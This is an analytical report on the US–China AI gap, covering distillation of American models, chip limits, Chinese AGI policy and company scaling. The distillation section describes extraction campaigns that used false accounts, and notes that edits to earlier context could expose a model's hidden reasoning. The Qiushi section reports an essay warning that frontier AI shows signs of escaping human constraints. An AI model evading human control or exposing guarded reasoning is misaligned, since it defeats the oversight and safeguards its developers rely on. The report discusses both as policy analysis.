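Anthropic said it identified the companies from internet addresses, metadata attached to the requests and signs of the infrastructure used to send them, and that in some cases industry partners had seen the same activity. It also said it traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release during MiniMax's campaign. These details make the allegations credible, but the February post contains no logs an outsider could check. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls.

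The US government went further in September, when a joint advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six developers and called distillation the "critical core" of their model development. The release dates of some models it cites don't support so strong a claim. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1, but GPT-5 came out months after the original versions of both, so its outputs could only have gone into later updates. The advisory also alleges that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Moonshot announced K3 only 37 days after Fable 5's release, which left time to use the data in late post-training but not in most of pre-training.

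China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In July it had said that many American companies distil Chinese models (CNA, 2026, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*). The technique is common and legal, but that doesn't settle whether Chinese companies used false accounts to get around Anthropic's ban on customers in China.

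### How much distillation contributes

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations replied that it was one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Neither side estimated how much distillation had contributed.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimated how much data the February allegations involved in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. If each exchange had 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. A comparable dataset for Olmo 3, an American open model Lambert worked on, had 20 billion. He concluded that this much data could meaningfully improve post-training but probably wasn't crucial.

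Lambert considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, but by his own conversion they would total 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens. Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to distil R1 into smaller models, so even a small campaign could matter if the answers were good and DeepSeek trained on them directly. By the September figures, Alibaba alone would have collected 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, assuming the same length per exchange.

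The benefit varies by skill. DeepSeek's distilled versions of R1 show this well, because the same teacher trained students of different sizes.

| Model | Active parameters | Mathematics (MATH) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

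The medium model kept nearly all of R1's mathematics score but lost almost a third of its science score. Epoch AI found that distillation saved several times the pre-training compute on the science test and orders of magnitude more on the mathematics test. From this evidence, which it calls patchy, Epoch guesses that distillation saves several times the compute across a broad range of skills, though probably not ten times.

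Distillation also can't replace reinforcement learning, which requires a model to learn from its own attempts at a task. Chinese developers still need their own chips to generate those attempts.

Anthropic's own test suggests that Claude's full reasoning is more valuable for distillation than summaries of it. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that a model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The 8.6-point difference measures the benefit of full reasoning over summaries. Measuring the total benefit of distillation would require the same model's score without any of Claude's data.

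DeepSeek's researchers have made the only estimate of distillation's effect that is measured in months. According to an article in The Information, summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, they put the gap at three to six months in internal discussions in October and thought it could widen to nine if distillation became impossible. At sixfold annual efficiency gains, those extra three to six months are equivalent to 1.6 to 2.4 times the compute. That is a little below Epoch AI's guess, and both figures suggest that distillation matters but is not the main explanation.

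### Will the gap widen?

The case for a wider gap is stronger now than in April 2026, when Epoch AI judged that the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips, while export controls and weak domestic production hold Chinese companies back. By the formula above, doubling the compute deficit would add two and a half to five months to the lag. In Rhodium's strict enforcement scenario, the national ratio doubles in 2027.

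Leading developers can also use their own models to speed up research, and they have more chips to run them on. In April, Epoch AI described those gains as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing. By November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR thought AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the speedup.

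Distillation has become harder as well. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new measures cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. Anthropic stopped new accounts from editing Claude's earlier context, since such edits can expose hidden reasoning. It also added automatic filters and now charges for most blocked requests. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.5, originally planned for November, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason.

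The November 2026 rule on rented chips could hurt Moonshot more than any other Chinese developer. Data centres outside China supplied most of its Nvidia computing power and were vital to training K3, according to Parekh. This reliance is also good evidence that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. If a model came out three months behind and no other Chinese company released a better one, the lag would reach nine months before a successor arrived with a six-month gap between releases, and 15 months with a one-year gap.

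Earlier predictions that Chinese models would fall behind, however, have not held up well. In July scaling01 argued that talk of catching up would end once Anthropic and OpenAI released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. About two months after Fable 5.1 came out, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it on the index Raschka chose, although that index may overstate Chinese models' capabilities. One reason to expect Chinese models to stay close is that, under the formula, the lag stays constant as long as the compute ratio does.

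Chinese developers may also replace what they have lost. Distillers can switch to American models with weaker defences, and Lambert thought it almost impossible to stop distillation completely. Tighter controls also give China more reason to develop its own chips, as experts argue in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026), an AFP report. That could narrow the gap later, but domestic production is too small to replace lost foreign chips in 2027, so the gap seems more likely to widen moderately that year than to remain stable.

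The first good test will be Chinese models whose training starts after mid-February 2027, when existing overseas data centres will start to need licences. Earlier models may still benefit from rented chips and from data collected before the new defences. If the later models are more than nine months behind on private benchmarks at release, and their developers take a year between releases, the view that the gap will widen will look right. A lag of three to six months at release would favour the view that the gap will stay about the same.

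If Chinese developers' progress slows, comparing the slowdown across skills could help analysts tell whether the cause is a loss of distillation or a shortage of chips. Losing distillation should most hurt agentic programming and tool use, which Anthropic says the distillers targeted. A chip shortage should slow progress more evenly and lead to smaller training runs.

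## Is the Chinese government trying to build AGI?

The Chinese government supports research into general AI, and its current five-year plan calls for exploring ways to develop it. But there is no public evidence of a central programme to build AGI with its own budget, chips and deadline. The government mostly funds and measures the use of AI across the economy. Analysts disagree about how much the official references to general AI mean, partly because the Chinese term is ambiguous.

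### One term, two meanings

The Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), in which *tongyong* means "general" or "general-purpose" and the rest means "artificial intelligence". It can mean AGI in the Silicon Valley sense, or just AI that handles many kinds of task, as any modern chatbot does. Superintelligence has a separate term. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, used both terms in *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), a dialogue with the AI researcher Zeng Yi.

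The meaning of one clause in the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, 探索通用人工智能发展路径, depends heavily on the translation. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took it as a declaration that China will develop AGI. A commenter objected that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" was a better translation of 通用人工智能, though he later called the phrase ambiguous.

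| Meaning of the term | The clause in English | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| AI that matches people at most cognitive work | Explore paths to developing AGI | AGI is a research aim in China's main planning document |
| AI that can do many kinds of task | Explore ways to develop general-purpose AI | The government supports the kind of model that companies already sell |

The wording slightly favours the first meaning, because the government would have little need to look for a path to something Chinese companies already sell. But "explore" is a weak verb in either translation, and the clause contains no target or date.

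The term isn't new either, having appeared in the government's 2017 AI development plan in a passing reference to mathematical models and theory. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) nonetheless calls the new plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. Translating the same six Chinese characters as "general-purpose AI" in 2017 and "AGI" in 2026 requires a reason to think their meaning has changed.

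ChatGPT's release could be such a reason. A few months later, in spring 2023, the Party's top leadership body, the Politburo, stressed the development of general AI. The *People's Daily* then explained the term in an article quoted at length in *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026). The newspaper contrasted AI built for specific tasks with general AI, "also known as strong AI", which can generalise as people do. Its example was a system that combines text, images and speech and draws on earlier experience to solve a new problem.

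Chan reads this as a description of general-purpose AI, and so does the Skeptic in the debate ChinaTalk staged in early 2025. They are right that the article contains nothing about machines that outthink people. But "strong AI", a term the Skeptic doesn't mention, usually means human-level AI. The definition falls somewhere between the two meanings in the table. It describes AI with human-like flexibility, without any claim that such a system would do most human work or improve itself.

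In June 2025 the industry ministry told officials to plan for both "general large models" and industry-specific ones. The contrast makes clear that "general" here means general-purpose. But *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, an October 2025 analysis from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, cites the instruction as a sign that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy.

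### What the documents commit the state to

| Date | Document | Reference to general AI | Main commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | One passing mention | World leadership in AI by 2030 |
| May 2023 | Beijing city measures | In the title and throughout | Computing power, training data and research funding |
| August 2025 | State Council's "AI+" opinions | No direct mention | Wide use of AI, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035 |
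| March 2026 | Five-year plan | One clause | "AI+", computing hubs and self-reliance in chips |

The Chinese government's clearest targets are for AI adoption. In its "AI+" opinions, the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets of more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. By 2035, it wants China to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent" economy and society. Jamestown describes the targets as linked to AGI, but the government could meet the first two with today's models if enough people used them.

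Beijing's city government came closer to committing to AGI. In its 2023 measures, it promised to combine computing power from several clouds, build open training datasets and fund research on large models. The measures also cover uses in medicine, finance and self-driving cars. Chan argues that the city uses "AI" and "general AI" almost interchangeably, which is a fair reading of most of the text. But one item calls for "new paths" to general AI through robots that learn from their surroundings and systems modelled on the brain. This looks like support for research towards something that doesn't exist yet.

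China's new five-year plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan, according to a count by Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute in DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a Stanford collection of expert comments. Analysts disagree about the plan's tone. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found it "remarkably subdued" about AI, while MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) stressed its promise of "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields. The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* concludes that the government is prioritizing wide use over an exclusive focus on frontier innovation.

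A five-year plan carries more weight than most policy papers. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that its priorities usually feed into the criteria for promoting provincial leaders. But officials can only be judged on something measurable, and the clause on general AI includes no metric.

Xi Jinping has called AI strategically vital, but he did not make AGI a goal in the main speeches that analysts cite. In 2018 he told the Politburo that scientists should venture into the "uncharted zones" of AI. In April 2025 he told the Politburo that China should gain the advantage in AI and build hardware and software that it controls itself. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, reports that he also warned of unprecedented risks. Jamestown acknowledges that Xi didn't use the term AGI in 2018 but says his speech presupposed AGI ambitions. But a leader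 who wanted China to be strong in every area of AI could have given the same speech.

### The case that AGI is a state goal

Jamestown argues that the government is pursuing frontier research and wide application together, because application brings growth and public support while research could eventually produce AGI under Chinese control. This argument doesn't rest on any single document, and it implies that the many policies on adoption are not evidence against an AGI goal. Jamestown also describes a division of labour in which the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and companies turn the results into products.

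The best evidence for this case is the research that state institutions have backed. In 2020 Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision researcher who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. The city government and two national ministries backed it. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a centre for AGI software in 2024, and in April 2025 Shanghai launched a funding call for general AI that covered robotics, scientific research and brain-inspired systems.

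Some of Jamestown's other examples are weaker evidence. A competition in Inner Mongolia drew more than 120 companies, and Anhui province ran one with more than 300 teams and offered subsidies to winners who set up there. Both had "general AI" in their titles, but entrants competed to apply it. Local governments regularly name such events after whatever Beijing is promoting.

*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), makes a different case. It calls general AI a "state-sponsored goal" that China pursues by several routes, and documents that many leading Chinese scientists doubt language models alone will achieve it. Zhu compares progress on large models to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Tang Jie, who founded Z.ai, thinks scaling still has a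 long way to go but also wants models to learn from the physical world. In March 2024, Wu Zhaohui, a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said China must explore several paths to general AI.

If Hannas and colleagues are right, a shortage of giant training clusters is weak evidence about whether the state wants AGI, because the state may be pursuing methods that need fewer chips. It could therefore seek AGI without frontier scaling.

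But their evidence is mostly about scientists. They searched for papers on general AI and language models and found 78, kept 63, and highlighted 24 as work on the models' shortcomings. The papers show that such research exists, but not how much the government spends on it. As the study notes, Western scientists have voiced similar doubts, and no one has inferred a national strategy from them. The study came out in January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1, so some of the scientists may since have changed their minds about how far language models can go.

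### The case that application comes first

Kristy Loke and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in The Wire China in the second half of 2025 that China was not racing to AGI. They wrote that most influential policy advisers saw current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. In their account, China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and it was unclear whether they even considered it desirable. The leaders wanted to use AI to move the economy beyond cheap exports.

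Singer and Sheehan describe "AI+" as a "policy meme", a slogan the leadership uses to tell officials and companies what it wants without assigning duties to particular ministries. Liaoning province, for example, responded by targeting a 100-billion-yuan AI industry by 2027. Brookings adds that the government has singled out manufacturing and robotics for support.

Chan also suggests why Beijing might care less about AGI than Washington does. Many Chinese experts expect slower progress and assume China could catch up even if the United States got there first. At a summit in Beijing in early 2026, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical approach once someone has shown it works. A government that believed this would have little reason to pay for a race. The belief is understandable given the experience of the electric car industry, but it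 would be a serious mistake if the first AGI could speed up the development of its successors.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Americans fit every new result into a story about how close AGI is, whereas China's leaders have no such endpoint in mind. He also said that AI is now by far the technology they care about most. They can therefore care a great deal about AI without aiming at AGI.

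Some of these arguments have held up better than others. Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote before the five-year plan, as did Chan, who noted in February 2026 that national policy rarely mentioned general AI. The plan's single clause slightly weakens that point. Thompson interviewed a dozen experts in September 2026 and found fading confidence that China isn't pursuing AGI, though much of his evidence concerned companies and researchers rather than the government.

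### Where the Believer and the Skeptic part

The Believer and the Skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate agree on nearly all the facts, including that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek met Premier Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of his company's breakthrough. The Believer thinks the government is starting to take AGI seriously. The Skeptic points out that hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD got the best seats at the meeting with Xi, and that the government wrote about applications in its work report afterwards.

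The Believer and the Skeptic also disagree about which statements to take seriously. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said China would not "blindly follow trends" or compete without restraint. The Skeptic believes him, while the Believer calls it diplomatic talk to calm Washington. Yet the Believer took Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, literally when he wrote of a transition from weak to strong AI. If bold statements always count as sincere and cautious ones as cover, no speech could prove the Believer wrong. The Skeptic similarly discounts evidence for the Believer's view by treating Liang's meetings as public relations.

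One of the Skeptic's arguments does rest on the government's conduct. Baidu showed its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for a licence to release it to the public, which suggests that Beijing will accept delays to keep control. This is weak evidence about whether the government is trying to build AGI, because a company can train its next model while it waits for permission to release the last one.

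ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case on government policy, but said it would reconsider if the government or major investors began radically concentrating resources and changed their public tone.

### Four signs of a state-led effort

A crash programme for AGI would probably need central government money, pooled chips, secrecy and an organisation in charge. China has run a crash programme before, to build nuclear weapons and a satellite, and Xi often invokes it.

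**Central funding.** The government spent about $300 million on the AI "megaproject" that followed the 2017 plan, according to the Skeptic, and divided it among dozens of small research projects. OpenAI spent more than 16 times as much on research compute in 2024 alone. After the Politburo's 2023 statement, the industry ministry opened a funding round that covered general AI, humanoid robots and the metaverse. The ministry asked for data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, half the number DeepSeek used to train V3. Later support has been much larger, but the Bank of China's trillion yuan, for instance, is for the whole AI industry and several others.

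The national computing network in the five-year plan can't combine scattered chips into one training cluster. In the DigiChina collection, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China describes it as a way to reduce waste. The plan also mentions exploring very large AI clusters, which would be more relevant to AGI if the government built one. As of February 2026, Chan saw no sign that Beijing was taking over data centres from Alibaba or Tencent. Beijing's limits on Nvidia imports are also evidence against a sprint to AGI.

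**Secrecy.** The evidence has moved towards the Believer's view. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that some DeepSeek staff had to hand in their passports because of their access to possible state secrets, and that provincial officials screened the company's potential investors. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Reuters reported in July 2026 that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. But Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro that November, so any such limits had not stopped the release of a leading model. A government protecting a valuable industry would also likely restrict staff in this way, whatever it thinks of AGI.

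Chan doubts that the government has a hidden AGI programme, because if it did, officials would discourage founders from talking about AGI in public. This isn't very convincing, since a government can allow public talk and still run a secret project. The physical evidence is better. A secret scaling project would need a huge data centre, and Epoch AI's satellite search found none on the scale of America's largest. A small programme on brain-inspired AI would be much easier to hide.

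China has no known national body with the job of building AGI, though several institutes have general AI in their names, including BIGAI and others in Chongqing and Hefei. The programme known by name in every ministry and province is "AI+".

China therefore fails most of these tests, which is strong evidence against a crash programme but weaker evidence against Jamestown's view that companies are building AGI with state help. The United States would fail most of the same tests, even though its companies are openly trying to build AGI. Ben Murphy of CSET, also in the DigiChina collection, writes that the five-year plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical approach in state-funded projects. If some of them choose AGI, public money could help fund it even if the leadership never adopted it as a goal.

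### Official alarm in November 2026

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on global AI governance signed Qing Yuan. The author wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

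According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Sheehan called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post also reports a milder reading, that the essay expresses the journal's own view and doesn't mark a change in policy. Some Chinese readers also take the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" more loosely, to mean a burst of intelligence.

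The warning is one sentence at the end of a paragraph on deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. Much of the essay is about unequal access to AI, slow international negotiations and American export controls. Its proposals for laws, technical monitoring and emergency plans to keep AI under human control closely follow a speech Xi gave in July. The essay does not call for a slowdown, and it recommends that countries begin with less sensitive topics such as disaster relief. It never uses the term for general AI. It applies the word *tongyong* to the technology only when calling AI a "general-purpose disruptive technology" that can improve itself.

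The official tone had been quite different two months earlier, when China's foreign ministry dismissed a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "fearmongering". The essay called for slower AI development and tighter export controls on China. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that the official criticism was mostly about how Amodei had portrayed China and barely touched on a slowdown. In private, some influential policy experts told them of their own growing worry about frontier risks. The *Qiushi* essay may therefore have brought an existing concern into the open. It may also have had a diplomatic purpose, because Xi met President Trump three days later and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on joint "guardrails" for AI.

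Chinese officials have other fears about AI that don't depend on AGI. In April the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in *Qiushi* about the use of AI in war (Trivium China, 2026). The Straits Times opinion column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argues that Beijing worries more about people using AI to tear society apart than about AI acting on its own.

The Believer argued in early 2025 that anyone who fears extinction from AGI must believe in AGI. This argument reasonably applies to the *Qiushi* essay, whose author, and presumably its editors, consider it possible that AI will escape human control. But they may think that is decades away, and one essay can't establish what the Politburo believes.

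The essay is some evidence of growing belief that AI could become extremely powerful, but almost none that the government intends to build AGI. People can fear a technology that somebody else is building, and American companies were ahead. Leaders who expected an intelligence explosion might try to reach it first, prevent it or negotiate limits, and the author recommends only regulation and cooperation.

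The same month, the Chinese news site ifeng reported that the government's economic planning agency had promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Given China's record, such promises merit some caution. The government began work on a general AI law in 2023, then put it off while its companies were trying to catch up with ChatGPT. In 2024 the Party leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, but Singer and Sheehan saw little sign of one in the following months.

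Singer and Sheehan also write that Beijing tends to loosen its rules when it feels behind in technology and tighten them when it feels strong, so faster legislation would not necessarily mean that its beliefs about AGI had changed. The content of the law will be better evidence of those beliefs than its speed. Rules on labelling and harmful content would continue existing policy, whereas limits on training, or on models that improve themselves, would suggest that the government takes the possibility of AGI seriously.

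## Are Chinese companies trying to scale to the frontier?

Some Chinese companies are, as far as their chips allow. Moonshot's founder has said since 2024 that AGI requires much more compute, and the company's models have grown quickly. DeepSeek also wants to build AGI, but took no outside money until 2026. Alibaba and ByteDance have much bigger budgets than either start-up, though their American counterparts spend several times more. A lack of chips explains most of the shortfall, but some companies have also chosen to use their money and chips for other things.

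### What the founders say

Moonshot founder Yang Zhilin stated his aim most clearly in a February 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*. He described AI as "just a set of scaling laws" and said progress requires more computing power. He was confident that Moonshot could train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP within a year. If the outside estimates are right, Kimi K2 used about a thirtieth of that in July 2025, and K3 about a fifth a year later. Yang evidently wanted to scale much faster than Moonshot has.

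By 2026 Moonshot's leaders were talking more about efficiency. Its president, Yutong Zhang, said at the World Economic Forum that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). In March Yang said that scaling was no longer only about adding resources (GMT8 Press, 2026). Any company short of chips would have good reason to say this, so it's weak evidence that Moonshot's aim had changed.

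Liang Wenfeng's fullest recent statement comes from a leaked record, unconfirmed by DeepSeek, of his 2026 meeting with investors. In the version The Low Down (2026) translated, he saw no ceiling to scaling language models. He wanted each DeepSeek model to help the company build the next one faster, which he considered the quickest route to AGI.

In *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Zhang reports that Liang attributed all of the American lead to computing power. Liang said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. If he meant H100s, that is less than 1% of the compute ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies can use, and a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy all 20,000 chips for about six months. Liang was asking for money at the time, so he had an incentive to stress the shortage.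 He also put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, a much larger gap than most outside tests have found.

Eddie Wu of Alibaba has set the most ambitious goal of the three. In September 2025 he told the company's annual cloud conference that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself. Alibaba sells the computing power this goal would require, so the speech was partly marketing.

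Researchers at these companies were more cautious at a Beijing summit in January 2026, transcribed in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, thought the US might have 10 to 100 times as much compute as China. He said that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of their compute into next-generation research, while his team used most of its compute to serve customers. He put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in three to five years at 20%, and called that very optimistic. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) attributes this estimate to the speakers generally, but in the transcript only Lin gives it. Yao Shunyu of Tencent thought the probability was "quite high", though he named chipmaking equipment as a main bottleneck. Tang Jie of Z.ai warned that the gap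 might be widening, and said his company would probably keep scaling while also looking for new methods.

### Budgets and private investment

The four largest American spenders announced a combined $650 billion in spending for 2026, an average of about $160 billion each. In February 2025, Alibaba pledged to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That comes to about $18 billion a year, a ninth of the American companies' average, though Wu said that September that Alibaba would spend more than it had pledged.

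ByteDance is private and doesn't have to publish its budget. Observatory Agent Phenomenology, a website of doubtful reliability, puts ByteDance's 2026 budget for AI infrastructure at $28 billion. If that is roughly right, ByteDance is spending about a sixth as much as the average American tech giant.

Tencent told investors in November 2025 that its capital spending for the year would fall short of its earlier guidance because of the limited supply of AI chips. The company had planned to spend more, so its low spending is weak evidence of its ambitions.

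Private investment figures make the difference look even larger. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. This measure covers money that investors put into private companies. It understates spending in both countries because it leaves out the data centres that Alibaba, Tencent and the American technology giants pay for from their own profits. It also misses much of what the Chinese state spends. DeepSeek, for example, relied entirely on Liang's personal wealth until the spring of 2026, according to The Information (2026), so it had no outside funding to count.

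### The fundraising of 2026

Moonshot and DeepSeek together raised about $29 billion in 2026, more than twice the AI Index's figure for all of China in 2025.

| Company | Date | Amount raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | December 2025 | $500 million | $4.3 billion |
| Moonshot | May 2026 | About $2 billion | Over $20 billion |
| Moonshot | Summer 2026 | $3.5 billion | $35 billion |
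| DeepSeek | Early summer 2026 | $7.4 billion | $54 billion before the new money |
| DeepSeek | Late 2026 | Nearly $16 billion | – |

Yang said the December money would pay for more chips to train K3 faster, according to TechNode (2025). Moonshot then had more than 10 billion yuan in cash and was in no hurry to list its shares, according to Caixin's *Moonshot AI Rules Out Quick IPO After Raising $500 Million* (2026). Eight months later it had filed confidentially to raise $3 billion in Hong Kong, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected date and $50 billion as the valuation. Cunningham reports that investors wanted more of the $3.5 billion round than Moonshot was offering.

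DeepSeek's change was sharper. Liang had once ruled out fundraising, a stock market listing and commercialisation, according to Sinocism (2026). The first round was roughly 50 billion yuan, of which Liang contributed 20 billion, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. A headline in The Information attributed the fundraising to alarm at Anthropic's Mythos, which would make it a direct response to American frontier AI.

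DeepSeek had other reasons to raise money. Huxiu's *DeepSeek首轮融资500亿元，梁文锋个人出资200亿元* (2026) describes rivals offering DeepSeek's researchers pay packages worth tens of millions of yuan, which the company found hard to match without shares that had a market value. It also says one V4 training run cost more than $500 million. If V4 used three times as much compute as V3 at the same price, renting the compute for the final run would have cost about $17 million, so the larger figure can't be that rental cost. It may include hardware or experiments.

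DeepSeek planned to raise another $7.4 billion in its second round. Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that the company suspended the round in July after Liang's remarks leaked, but it eventually raised more than twice the planned amount. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* lists some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors. In the first round, the national AI investment fund had supplied only 1 billion yuan, or about 2% of the total.

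### Growth in model size

Moonshot and DeepSeek have both more than doubled the total size of their models, but the number of active parameters has grown much faster at Moonshot than at DeepSeek.

| Models compared | Time between them | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 to K3 | 12 months | 1 to 2.8 trillion (2.8 times) | 32 to 104 billion (3.3 times) |
| DeepSeek-V3 to V4 Pro | 16 months | 0.67 to 1.6 trillion (2.4 times) | 37 to 49 billion (1.3 times) |

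If V4 used about three times as much training compute as V3, most of the increase came from additional data. Moonshot's growth is clearer evidence of scaling, but other Chinese developers haven't matched it. Shen (2026) writes in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that K3 was larger at release than any recent flagship model from Moonshot's domestic rivals.

### Data centres for AI companies

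DeepSeek's reported order of 160,000 Huawei chips is for inference, and the company has no current plans to train models on them, according to TechNode (2026), which cites Bloomberg. That makes the order look less like a plan for a giant training run, though the chips could still help with training indirectly by freeing DeepSeek's Nvidia chips from serving users.

The evidence for the data centre itself is fairly good. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026) reported that in April 2026 DeepSeek advertised jobs based in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. The reported number of chips comes from unnamed sources, and delivery depends on how many Huawei can make. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a site of about one gigawatt that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek has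 not confirmed the plan.

A site already running in the same city may belong to a more serious scaling effort. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that the site holds 123,000 H100e, 1.5 times as many as Huawei's Horinger campus, and says ByteDance may own and use the chips. The operator, VNET, has said the campus is for large language models and handles requests related to training. Even at 16% of peak speed, the site could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about two months.

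Epoch AI projects that the Ulanqab site will reach 388,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2027, at a total cost of $26.5 billion. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects only 141,000 H100e at the Horinger site in early 2028. If the new chips at Ulanqab come from Huawei, as Epoch AI believes the current ones did, the expansion would take the equivalent of about 30% of Huawei's expected 2026 output, which may be more than one customer can get.

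### Companies with other priorities

Many Chinese developers spread their effort over products that do little for frontier scaling. Lin said Alibaba released models with only 3 to 4 billion parameters because phone makers asked for that size. Qwen3 covers 119 languages and dialects, and the Qwen team also builds smaller tools for Alibaba's cloud customers. MiniMax spends heavily on training video models.

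Low prices also suggest that some companies care more about winning users than about saving chips for training. Gordon gives these prices per million output tokens in July 2026:

| Model | Price |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 |
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 | $0.87 |

A cheap model attracts more use, which takes up chips that could train the next one. But DeepSeek's low price partly reflects lower costs, since V4 needs only about a quarter as much computation per token as its predecessor, according to Huxiu. Moonshot's higher price looks more like an attempt to ration compute, though demand for K3 still strained its capacity.

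Liang thinks far too many Chinese companies are building base models, duplicating each other's work and spreading resources thinly. He expects only three or four to remain in serious competition. If he is right, some companies will give up on frontier models while the rest scale faster, and an average across all Chinese developers would not show either trend.

### Unwilling or unable?

In October 2026, Chinese sellers were asking scarcity prices for H200 servers, which a company would have no reason to pay if it didn't want to scale. Large technology companies were also increasingly buying restricted Nvidia B300s directly instead of through intermediaries, according to a Chinese press report summarised in ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). This is good evidence that Chinese companies want more compute than they can get, but it doesn't show whether they want it for training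 or for serving customers.

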